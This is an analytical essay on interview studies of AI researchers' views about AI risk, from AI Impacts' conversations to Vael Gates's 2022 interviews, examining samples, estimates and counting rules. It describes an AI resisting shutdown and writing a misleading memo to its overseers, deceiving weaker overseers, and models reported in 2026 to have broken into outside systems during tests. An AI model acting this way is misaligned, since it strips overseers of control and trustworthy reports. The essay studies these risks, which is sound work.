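# Interviewing AI Researchers About AI Risk, as Evidence and as Outreach

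## Why interview AI researchers about risk, and who did it first?

Since at least 2015, people who worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe have interviewed AI researchers about the danger. They want to know what the people who build and study these systems think of it, and some also hope to interest the researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. AI Impacts, a small group that researches the future of AI, held seven of these conversations between 2015 and 2019. Vael Gates ran the largest project of this kind, with 97 interviews in February and March 2022.

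### What an interview can do that a survey can't

These interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has a fixed list of questions but can reorder them, skip some or ask follow-ups. In a survey, researchers ask hundreds or thousands of people the same questions so they can count and compare the answers. An interviewer can explore the reasoning behind an answer, and both people can notice if they are talking about different things.

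In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, from August 2019, Robert Long asked Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, how likely advanced AI was to pose a significant risk of harm without significant additional effort. Davis wasn't sure the question was well defined, since AI poses no risk unless people keep working on it. He therefore assumed a world without AI safety institutes or any worry about regulation. He thought it fairly likely that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm, but he put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. A questionnaire would have recorded only one number or a blank, and readers couldn't have told which risk he had in mind.

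Interviews can also record unpublished opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which drew on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, points out that many of the field's opinions circulate over lunch at the labs and never reach the literature.

Interviews take time to hold, transcribe and edit, so samples are small, and the questions aren't worded uniformly. The interviewer can also influence the answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal began by admitting that the team hadn't really planned how to talk to people. Bergal later introduced a restatement of one of Shah's points about neural networks as "the bad interviewer thing where I put words in your mouth". Shah accepted the restatement, but it's unclear whether he would have put it that way himself.

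Interviewers have had two aims. One is to learn what researchers think. Stanford HAI's announcement of a talk by Gates, *HAI Weekly Seminar Vael Gates*, gave as the motive that society doesn't understand how AI researchers see the benefits and risks of their own work. The other is field-building, which means bringing more people, skills and money into a research field, here AI safety. In *AI Risk Discussions website*, the post that launched the 2022 project's website, the team said it hoped readers would forward the site to technical AI researchers. A single conversation can serve both aims, because a researcher who spends an hour on the arguments for AI risk may become more interested in them.

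Gates presented two such arguments to the 2022 interviewees. Both concern very capable future systems, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence). In those interviews, the term loosely meant very general AI, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs.

The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Designers have to turn what they want into a goal a machine can pursue, and that goal leaves things out. A weak system that pursues the flawed goal does little damage, but a powerful one may achieve it in ways nobody wanted.

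According to the instrumental incentives argument, highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, which is also dangerous. Staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal, so it will have this incentive even if nobody builds in a wish to survive.

Researchers were already disputing both claims in the 2019 interviews, for different reasons that a survey might not have recorded. Davis thought that any AI with roughly human intelligence would need common sense, and would therefore see no point in turning the world into paperclips. He also thought it fairly easy to design a machine that people can turn off, unless the machine runs something like the power grid or its builder is malicious. Shah said the classic arguments describe a system that divides cleanly into a goal and an intelligence that serves it, whereas the systems he knew looked more like bundles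 of rules of thumb. This made him less confident in the arguments, but he didn't offer it as proof of safety.

### Brains before risk, 2015 and 2016

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, published notes of a conversation about AI risk before AI Impacts did. *A conversation with Paul Christiano* (2015) records a discussion on 2 May 2015 between Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead and Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, for an investigation into the subject. They spoke two months before AI Impacts posted anything similar.

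AI Impacts' own first conversation was with Steve Potter, a neuroengineer at Georgia Tech. Katja Grace wrote to him after coming across an old article of his. *Steve Potter on neuroscience and AI* (Grace, 2015) explains that the question was whether reverse engineering the brain would supply much of the software for general AI. Potter struggled to think of cases where neuroscience had helped with AI's higher-level ideas. AI Impacts' notes, *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), record that he expected a robot butler that could pass for human to take more than a hundred years, and they contain nothing about risk.

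The next interview was with Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley. In *Tom Griffiths on Cognitive Science and AI*, Adamson (2016) again asked what the study of human minds could offer AI, but this time two of the questions touched on safety. Griffiths answered one of them, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, by saying that other people are already autonomous agents able to destroy all human life, and that they mostly operate safely. How societies raise "human-compatible humans" might therefore offer some lessons for AI, though not about machines that surpass human intelligence or modify themselves.

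Both documents summarize an expert's main points. In 2019 AI Impacts published lightly edited transcripts, so a reader can check how Davis arrived at his estimate of one in a hundred.

### Five relative optimists

The 2019 project was about risk from the start. AI Impacts wanted to explore arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe "by default" (AI Impacts, *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*), and Bergal (2019) called the project "our AI optimism project" in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. The team therefore interviewed prominent researchers, inside and outside AI safety, who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be developed safely (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*).

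Of the five interviewees, Christiano by then worked on the safety team at OpenAI, Shah and Adam Gleave were doctoral students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Robin Hanson was an economist at George Mason University. Davis was the only AI researcher in the group from outside the safety field.

Shah's estimate is easy to misread when quoted without its scope. Bergal asked him how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". He said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90% despite worrying that it was overconfident. In its summary, AI Impacts calls the figure extremely rough and defines it as the chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even if current longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) do nothing more about it. The figure leaves out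 other ways AI could go badly, and Shah gave it before adjusting for what other researchers believe.

Bergal's post introducing the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, turned this into a much broader claim, an "unusually large" 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. In the comments, Shah warned readers not to take the number too seriously. On another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. He had also been speaking to only three people, with no plan to publish. When a reader asked what made 90% unusual among safety researchers, the reply was that this was a personal impression from conversations, mostly with worried people in the San Francisco Bay Area.

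The other interviewees' figures measure different things again. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano speaks of "10% doominess". When an interviewer, Ronny Fernandez, asks what that means, Christiano explains that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and adds that he made the number up. Gleave's and Hanson's estimates come from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* and *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

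| Interviewee | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | under 1% | chance that autonomous AI is one of our major problems within 200 years |
| Shah | about 10% | chance of extinction by AI that works against humans, without further longtermist effort |
| Christiano | 10% | expected loss of the future's value through failure to align AI |
| Gleave | 60–70% | chance that advanced AI, once it exists, poses a significant risk of harm without extra safety work |
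| Hanson | at least a century | time until human-level AI (he gave no probability of disaster) |

It wouldn't make sense to average the entries in that column. They also make "optimist" an odd word for some of these people, as a reader called MichaelA objected in a comment on the copy that AI Impacts (2020) posted to a forum. The word might lead someone who hadn't read the interviews to conclude that the risk was too small to bother about. MichaelA quoted a story from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant perhaps ten percent, and Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if we may die of it.

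The objection seems right, and the interviewees had partly anticipated it. Shah called himself optimistic relative to alignment researchers and possibly pessimistic relative to the general public. Christiano saw his 10% estimate as a reason to do safety work. He thought good preparation might cut the loss to 5%, and one more person might contribute a thousandth of that improvement. That would be one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he considered well worth the effort.

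Christiano's argument for starting low has a problem, though. He reasoned that if a hundred separate things each destroyed a tenth of the future's value, only 0.9^100 of it would remain, about one part in 38,000, so few things can be that bad and any particular candidate probably isn't. A reader disputed this beneath *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, the newsletter in which Shah summarised four of the interviews. The argument shows where the value lies, but that doesn't establish what is probable. For a man falling from a 90-storey building, most of the expected value lies in the worlds where there happens to be a net, but he will still almost certainly hit the ground.

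### What the optimism rested on

Bergal concluded that it rested mostly on a belief that AGI will develop gradually and that people will fix problems as they find them. All five interviewees seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump. But the supporting note covers only four of them, and Davis's transcript contains nothing about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger.

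Support for the belief that problems will be fixed in time is more uneven. Shah gave it as his main reason, arguing that AI systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and that researchers will learn from the small failures. Gleave expected hundreds of times more people to work on the problem once it was near, but he also complained that the field was chasing flashy results and neglecting reliability. Bergal counts Christiano as holding this belief too, but in the quoted passage he is describing a view common among machine-learning researchers, that they'll try a lot of things and it will probably work out. He himself says that relying on a ton of trial and error seems "pretty bad".

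Bergal saw this as a crux between the optimists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. Bergal's impression was that MIRI researchers expect advanced AI to arrive fast and possibly abruptly, and expect developers to hack around each problem and redeploy. The project interviewed no one from MIRI, so it can't show that the two camps are divided by their views on gradual progress. The belief does affect Shah's estimate of the risk. He said he would put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week.

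Many of the reasons weren't technical. Besides the points about repairs and gradual progress, Bergal listed the ideas that plenty of technical problems that look intractable are solved within about ten years, and that evolution built very little into human babies. Shah later wrote that most of his optimism came from general considerations like these, and much less from his specific technical disagreements. Bergal had been inclined to defer to safety researchers on AGI, but some of these looked like questions for economists, sociologists or neuroscientists. That seems correct, since expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority on whether a company will withdraw a faulty product when doing so costs it money.

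Interviews with five people chosen for their optimism can show that certain arguments exist and that informed people hold them. They can also show what people disagree about, partly because AI Impacts asked what evidence would change the interviewees' minds. Christiano would watch for systems that behave well only until they can betray their overseers, Gleave for arms races and for proof that certain speculative technical problems are real, and Hanson for single innovations that transform a system's performance. Large surveys are needed to find out how common these views are among AI researchers.

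Hanson's views were the furthest from the interviewers' own. When Bergal described field-building to him, he asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. He said it makes sense to build a field only shortly before anyone needs it, and in 2019 he thought human-level AI was one to several centuries away. He also worried that loud early alarms would teach the public to ignore later warnings.

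Hanson also complained that those worried about AI hurried to answer careless remarks by high-status people while neglecting their longest-standing and most thoughtful critics. Gleave and Shah felt the lack of contact too, and both told the interviewers that they didn't understand why others in the field disagreed with them. Hanson suggested that AI Impacts, already a go-between, seek funding for an event where the two sides would meet. He said the interviews would be well worth the trouble if they started "that actual conversation".

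Some of it happened, though not quite as he had pictured it. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* is a long reply by a reader who disagreed with almost everything Hanson had said and offered the post as brainstorming. The series that closed with *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) included a direct discussion between Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who had argued with Hanson more than a decade before Hanson's interview.

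## How were the 97 interviews of 2022 done, and what did researchers say?

Vael Gates mostly wrote to strangers, whereas AI Impacts had chosen its 2019 interviewees for opinions they already held. Most of the strangers had given little thought to what the world might look like in fifty years or to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. The conversations took place over Zoom and typically lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

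### Who took part

Ninety-two of the interviewees had written 2021 papers for NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The other five were chosen through recommendations. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes these five as generally more senior people at particular organisations, whose opinions about safety seemed especially worth hearing.

The 97 interviews came from two projects. Eighty-six people took part in an academic study reviewed by a university ethics board, and Gates didn't expect to publish their transcripts. The other eleven (six conference authors and the five recommended experts) agreed beforehand that Gates could publish theirs without names, and those came out in May 2022. That July, Gates emailed the 86 to ask whether they would share theirs too. Of the 82 who replied, 72 said yes. Their transcripts and the first eleven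 make up the 83 on *Interviews*, a page in the archive of the project's website. Two interviewees, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later let Gates publish their conversations under their own names.

The opinions in the first eleven transcripts are unusually informed. Gates noted that the five experts had thought about alignment far more than most, and that the larger group's arguments were generally less developed.

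Most of the 97 interviewees were in academia, and 87 were men. Their median age was about 30, estimated from the year each person finished a first degree. PhD students were the largest group, at 38, while only three interviewees were full professors. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, though only 27 had been undergraduates there. Eleven had taken their first degree in China, but only four interviewees worked there.

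### The script

Gates first asked interviewees about their own area of research, then what excited and worried them most about AI. They hoped for better health care, self-driving cars and much convenient automation. They worried about biased systems, surveillance, manipulation and military uses. A few feared that academics would lose their place in the field, or that AI would enter another "winter", a long stall in progress. Gates then asked what the world would look like at least fifty years from now. Most hadn't thought about it, and many said it was a very difficult question.

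Before asking about AGI, Gates gave a short speech. Gates first described how a neural network called AlexNet set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and then described GPT-3, a language model that could write text, translate, and do some coding and mathematics. Gates asked the interviewee to imagine that money and talent kept going into the field and that algorithms and hardware kept improving. This might scale up to very general systems, able to do the work of a chief executive or a scientist, Gates said, or researchers might hit a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked whether such systems would ever exist, and if so, when. Apart from the remark about a limit, Gates gave only reasons to expect AGI, and interviewees heard them just before they answered.

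Gates introduced both risk arguments with a "CEO AI". For the alignment argument, someone tells this system to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. But engineers find it hard to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimize. Gates then stated the argument and asked what the interviewee thought of it.

In the instrumental incentives argument, which continues the story, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves things out.

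The later questions varied with the time left and the interviewee's interest. Gates asked whether people had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, whether they would work on alignment, and what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes. Of the 41 people who answered the question about colleagues, 18 wanted them to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 said AI was overhyped. Only 28 people discussed policy, and 11 of them thought policymakers didn't know enough.

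Gates also argued back during the interviews. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) described the typical interview as a "healthy back-and-forth discussion", and the first two core questions sometimes took so long that the interview never reached instrumental incentives.

### What they answered

The *AI Risk Discussions website* explains that Sam Huang tagged the transcripts with short labels that group similar answers, and Maheen Shermohammed did the quantitative analysis. Anyone who accepted a claim at any point in the conversation counts as accepting it, even if they also rejected it.

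| Claim | Accepted at some point | Rejected at some point | People with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen | 73 | 30 | 96 |
| The alignment argument is valid | 55 | 58 | 95 |
| The instrumental incentives argument is valid | 55 | 51 | 91 |

The two middle columns overlap because people changed or qualified their answers. Nine said both that AGI would come and that it wouldn't. At least 18 called the alignment argument both valid and invalid at different points, and at least 15 did the same with the instrumental incentives argument. It is therefore correct to report either that 58% accepted the alignment argument or that 61% rejected it. The wording probably adds to the confusion, since each argument combines a prediction with a claim that the outcome is dangerous. When Gates presented the instrumental incentives argument to the Stanford audience, one person agreed about the incentive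 but was unsure of the danger.

Of the 68 academics who answered both questions, only 44% accepted both arguments. Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had agreed much less with the argument about instrumental incentives than with the one about alignment, but the final counts showed similar agreement with each (60% and 58%).

Opinions also differed by field. More than half of the computer vision researchers never called the alignment argument valid, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who worked on near-term safety, privacy, fairness and related subjects. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so these proportions are rough.

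Of the people interviewed, 73 (75%) said AGI would come, but they disagreed widely about when. In the figures on *Interviews*, 32% of the 73 said within 50 years, which is just under a quarter of the whole sample. 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200, and 28% gave a very wide range. The total exceeds 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

Researchers who said AGI would never happen most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Others thought that human creativity or biology was special, that AI would need a body, or that scientists would have to understand the brain first. Gates answered some of them by pointing out that evolution produced humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. That's a good reply to someone who thinks general intelligence is impossible to build, but a much weaker one to someone who merely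 sees no route to it from today's methods.

All of these answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They also predate PaLM, Gato and other models from April and May 2022, which Gates thought had strengthened the case for scaling by the time of the June talk. The dates show what people expected in early 2022, so it would be misleading to quote them as what AI researchers expect now.

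About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment, though Gates warned that people who recognised the second term couldn't necessarily define it. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument at some point, 30 hadn't heard of AI alignment.

### The interactive walkthrough

Lukas Trötzmüller, with guidance and some writing from Gates, turned the conversations into an interactive walkthrough meant to resemble the interview. Its five chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, the ways AI might be dangerous, and working on safety. Each chapter opens with an argument and asks whether the reader agrees. Readers who disagree can choose an objection from a list, read a short article with possible counterarguments, and mark whether they find them plausible. They then return to the start of the chapter.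 At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's.

Trötzmüller and Gates wanted to lay out the common arguments and weren't necessarily trying to convince anyone. But the format puts more pressure on doubters, because it sends only them to counterarguments. The chapter on how AI might be dangerous has no counterarguments. Trötzmüller also had reservations about the rigour of some arguments.

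The walkthrough also drew on a second set of interviews. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Trötzmüller interviewed 22 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He recruited them through the movement's online groups and interviewed only people who said either that general AI couldn't plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside bad actors who use it as a tool, or that effective altruists overrated AI safety.

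More than half of the 22 didn't work with AI professionally. Several of their arguments were about physical and social limits. One person thought AGI would consume so much power that people would rather use the computing for something else. Another said that humanity's strength comes from millions of people organised in groups, so a single superintelligent system could never defeat it. Trötzmüller learned of more objections from the interviews, but he deliberately didn't count how often each one came up, so the interviews can't show how common any of them is, even among sceptical effective altruists.

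### Objections and replies

Most of the walkthrough's objections and counterarguments come directly from Gates's interviews, and Gates went over the main ones in the Stanford talk.

A common objection was that researchers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI, though the tag for this covered quite a mixture of answers. Gates found the view confusing. Developers might keep getting better at alignment, but Gates doubted that this would be enough, given who is building the systems and what their goals are. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the objection, because companies also have commercial reasons to make products that do what customers ask.

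The objection has more support now than it had in 2022. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, argues that overseeing systems less intelligent than people shouldn't be very hard, and that the difficulty lies in overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. If so, success with weaker models is only limited evidence about the systems Gates was describing.

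Other interviewees pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and society copes. Gates replied that most humans have far less power than a very general AI might have, and that an AI's values could be much stranger than any person's because people share a biology and much of their culture. The reply about power is more convincing, because the harm a badly motivated person does depends heavily on how much power they hold, and some heads of state have done enormous harm. The reply about strange values is less certain, since language models learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it.

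Many researchers expected developers to test systems and fix the faults before release. Gates asked about instrumental incentives partly to answer this. Trial and error works while people can still withdraw a system that fails, but a capable system might resist being withdrawn, or hide the fault as the CEO AI does in its memo. This reply depends on the instrumental incentives argument, so an interviewee who rejected that argument could consistently keep trusting tests.

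Both sides could cite events from 2026. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which is what the objectors would have predicted. The same month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described how its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The incidents show that a test can itself cause harm, but they don't show a system fooling its testers, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers depend on companies voluntarily giving them access, and often get little time.

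Interviewees also objected to both arguments that nobody would design the objective that way. In the talk, Gates described designers who had set a bad objective by accident. They wanted a simulated boat to win a race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in a corner of the course collecting bonuses. The example shows that a bad objective doesn't require a foolish or malicious designer, but it doesn't rule out better objectives. Gates described research on systems that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask. At that point in the argument, the two sides mainly disagree about whether such methods will be ready in time and whether companies will use them.

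The other popular answer to instrumental incentives was oversight by people or other AI systems. Gates would have welcomed good oversight, but thought an AI could deceive an overseer that reasons less well than it does. The Anthropic document treats the same difficulty as central to the problem. Using a second AI as the overseer helps only if people can trust that AI.

Some people said that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Gates mentioned this objection without discussing it further, but it's a good one. The alignment argument is about systems that fail to do *exactly* what their designers intended, and people live with inexact tools all the time. To show that such systems are dangerous, the argument has to say how far they will depart from what was intended and how much harm a powerful system could do as a result.

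Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this influenced some of those answers. The talk contains no reply on misuse. It doesn't strictly need one, because both arguments could be valid even if criminals and governments are the greater danger. But neither argument gives a researcher deciding what to work on a reason to put misalignment first.

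Gates had the most sympathy for people who said it's hard to predict how future systems will fail until they are closer. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s would have known nothing about deep learning and could hardly have made much progress. Gates agreed that waiting would make sense if AGI were 300 years away, but thought it might be only 10, 20 or 40 years away. Most interviewees never named a date within fifty years, so for many of them waiting made sense given their own forecasts.

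## How well do the interviews show what AI researchers think?

Gates's percentages describe 97 people and may not describe AI researchers in general. Gates didn't choose the 97 at random. Even if he had, the 58% who accepted the alignment argument would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Most of the other errors probably make researchers look more receptive to the arguments than they were.

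### Who agreed to talk

Few of the conference authors Gates emailed agreed to talk, even though they were offered payment. In a comment beneath the first transcripts, Gates recalled that the response rate was usually under 5%. At that rate, 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 emails. The interviews would give a biased picture if the people who replied thought differently from those who didn't, and nobody knows whether they did.

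The email presented the project as a study of how productive researchers see AI and the future of the field, and it didn't mention AI safety. This avoided a bias, since people who already worry about a subject are keener to discuss it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience that chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two groups differed in other ways, and AI advanced a lot between the surveys, but self-selection probably explains some of the gap.

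Gates didn't remove that bias entirely, because the email gave "the largest benefits and risks of AI" as a sample topic. Gates also thought the sample leaned toward friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. Friendly people may be more willing to agree with a stranger's argument, which would raise acceptance a little. The absence of busy people could shift it in either direction.

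AI Impacts did more than Gates did to find out who was missing from its 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the team looked up demographic details for many of the nonrespondents. Women had taken part at about two-thirds of the usual rate, and people with first degrees from Asia at 84% of it. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts had invited, which is close to their share of Gates's interviewees (eight of 97). Gates has no similar comparison for other characteristics.

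### What happened in the conversation

Gates paid the interviewees, presented a case for worrying about AI, and then asked what they thought of it. People in that position may shift their answers toward what they think the interviewer hopes to hear, which is called a demand effect. This pushes acceptance of the arguments up. Gates also pushed it up by arguing back, because anyone who rejected an argument could expect to hear another reason to accept it.

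Many interviewees still rejected the arguments. A written questionnaire puts less social pressure on people, so it offers a rough check on the interview results. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. The most comparable figure from the interviews is the 60% who accepted the instrumental incentives argument.

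The nine-point gap doesn't measure the demand effect, because Field's statement doesn't mention danger, about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and ChatGPT had come out between the two studies. But the similar results suggest that Gates's presence didn't create most of the agreement. Field also assigned each respondent a short text to read at random, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Their answers barely changed, although they couldn't raise objections and get replies, as Gates's interviewees could.

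Gates skipped some questions with some people. This hardly affects the main results, because at least 91 of the 97 people interviewed answered each of the three central questions. It has a much larger effect on the results about whether people would work on alignment. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended not to ask them this if they had said AGI would never come or had rejected the arguments. Thirteen people expressed some interest, which is 24% of the 55 who answered but only 13% of everyone interviewed. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since Gates mostly skipped people who were likely to say no.

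Skipping questions can also create misleading patterns. Across the whole sample, 21% of the people who accepted the alignment argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who gave other answers. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, the figures were 32% and 31%, so the gap in the whole sample isn't good evidence that accepting the argument makes people want to work on the problem. The comparison among those 50 is also inconclusive, because the doubters Gates did ask about alignment research may have been unusually interested in it.

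### Tags and counting

Sam Huang did most of the tagging, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. The tagging wasn't blinded, so they could see details that might sway their judgment, and Gates didn't check every tag. It's hard to say which way the resulting errors skew the results. A second person could tag the public transcripts without seeing the original tags, and the rate of agreement would show how far to trust those tags.

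The results can depend heavily on how interviewees are classified by field. The team did this in two ways, using either what people said in the interview or their websites and Google Scholar pages. Based on the interviews, about ten people were deep learning researchers, and 55% of them never called the alignment argument valid. Based on the web pages, there were 26, and the share was 35%. Someone could therefore report that most deep learning researchers rejected the argument or that most accepted it, depending on the classification.

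The counting rule more predictably raises the acceptance figures, because one favourable answer was enough to count someone as accepting an argument. On alignment, 55 people called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, but only 95 people answered, so at least 18 did both. At most 37 people, or 39% of those who answered, accepted the argument and never rejected it.

By the same calculation, at most 40 of the 91 people who answered the question about instrumental incentives (44%) were consistently favourable. These figures are limits, not exact counts, because some people may have given answers that fit neither label. For AGI, the calculation gives at least seven people with both answers, and the actual number was nine.

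The counting rule also makes any demand effect worse. Someone who says no, hears Gates's reply and politely concedes the point is counted as accepting the argument, even if they later express doubt. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates checked four of the nine people who had given both answers about AGI, and all four had started by saying it wouldn't happen. Gates may have persuaded them, or they may have been polite. Counting final answers wouldn't show which, but it would separate people who came to accept an argument from people who later doubted it.

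### Do researchers at better universities agree more?

Gates also looked for traits that predict who will accept the arguments. People who accepted both tended to work at higher-ranked universities (Spearman's rho = -0.37, n = 67, p = 0.002). Spearman's rho measures how closely two rankings match, on a scale from -1 to 1, and is negative here because the best university has rank 1. The p-value means that if there were no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about once in 500 tries.

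But the project tested so many correlations that some would probably look significant by chance, a problem known as multiple comparisons. The row numbers in the first table of correlations fit a grid of 12 outcomes, such as accepting an argument or having heard of AI safety, against 31 background traits, which makes 372 tests. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce about 19 positive results at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and the table lists 17. Under the same assumption, chance would produce at least one p-value as low as the one for university rank about half the time.

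The tests aren't independent, since accepting both arguments overlaps with accepting either one, so these figures are only a guide. A common and strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.00013. The p-value for the university result is far above that. Gates reported the figure with a warning that it was not corrected for multiple comparisons.

The link could still be real. Interviewees from higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept each argument separately and to expect AGI, but those results come from the same people and the same ranking, so they don't confirm the link independently. The grid that used fields from web pages had 26 results with p-values under 0.05, compared with about 18 expected by chance. The strongest was that people who worked on inference were more likely to have heard of both AI safety and AI alignment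 (p = 0.00009). This result passes even the strict test, but only about nine interviewees worked on inference, and having heard of a subject doesn't imply agreement with any view about it.

Gates used these patterns to plan outreach, hoping to contact more researchers in inference and reinforcement learning and expecting to be less interested in those in computer vision and optimization. Gates also warned that the data on fields were chaotic. Such weak evidence is enough for choosing whom to email next, but it doesn't show that the best researchers find the arguments convincing. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers in industry and those early in their careers seemed more worried, but Gates found no clear difference by sector or age.

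### Later interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. About 14% of the 182 people they invited took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven participants worked, or had worked, at one of the companies building the most advanced models.

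The interviewers gave everyone the same definitions of the main terms. They defined an intelligence explosion, for example, as AI developing better AI, which develops still better AI even faster, until the process no longer needs people. Gates had left AGI vague, and seven of the 2022 interviewees said they couldn't discuss its safety without knowing what type of AGI it was. Shared definitions make the answers easier to compare, but they also lead people to think about a particular scenario.

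Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field and colleagues had looked for people who had already written or thought about the subject, so this doesn't mean 80% of AI researchers would do the same. The participants' reasons are more informative than the count. Participants in 18 interviews said that automated research would make other AI risks worse, and those in 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

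Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. Some participants thought this was because company staff see progress firsthand. Others pointed out that people who already believe in this path tend to join these companies, and that the companies benefit from exaggerating what their systems can do. Whatever the reason, the mix of employers in a sample can affect a study's conclusions. About two-thirds of Gates's interviewees worked only in academia, so they're a poor guide to opinion inside the leading companies.

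Field developed the themes alone. For the charts, Claude read the transcripts one at a time and classified each person's position or marked it as unclear. Nobody measured how often a second human coder would have agreed. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who answered clearly expected this. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

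Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, all of whom took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many criticised MIRI, but McLean couldn't find anyone from MIRI who was available to reply. McLean also warned against assuming that interviewees rejected a view because they hadn't expressed it. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over and two explicitly disagreed, but the positions of the other eight are unclear. Similarly, 17 people told Gates that misuse was the bigger problem, but Gates had no standard question about misuse, so the other 80 may or may not have agreed.

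### What surveys can add

Interviews can help researchers choose a survey's questions. Field took 42 of Gates's transcripts, used Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into statements for the 2025 survey. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The survey also found that 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are consistent, but a single question about whether someone is worried would not have shown this overlap.

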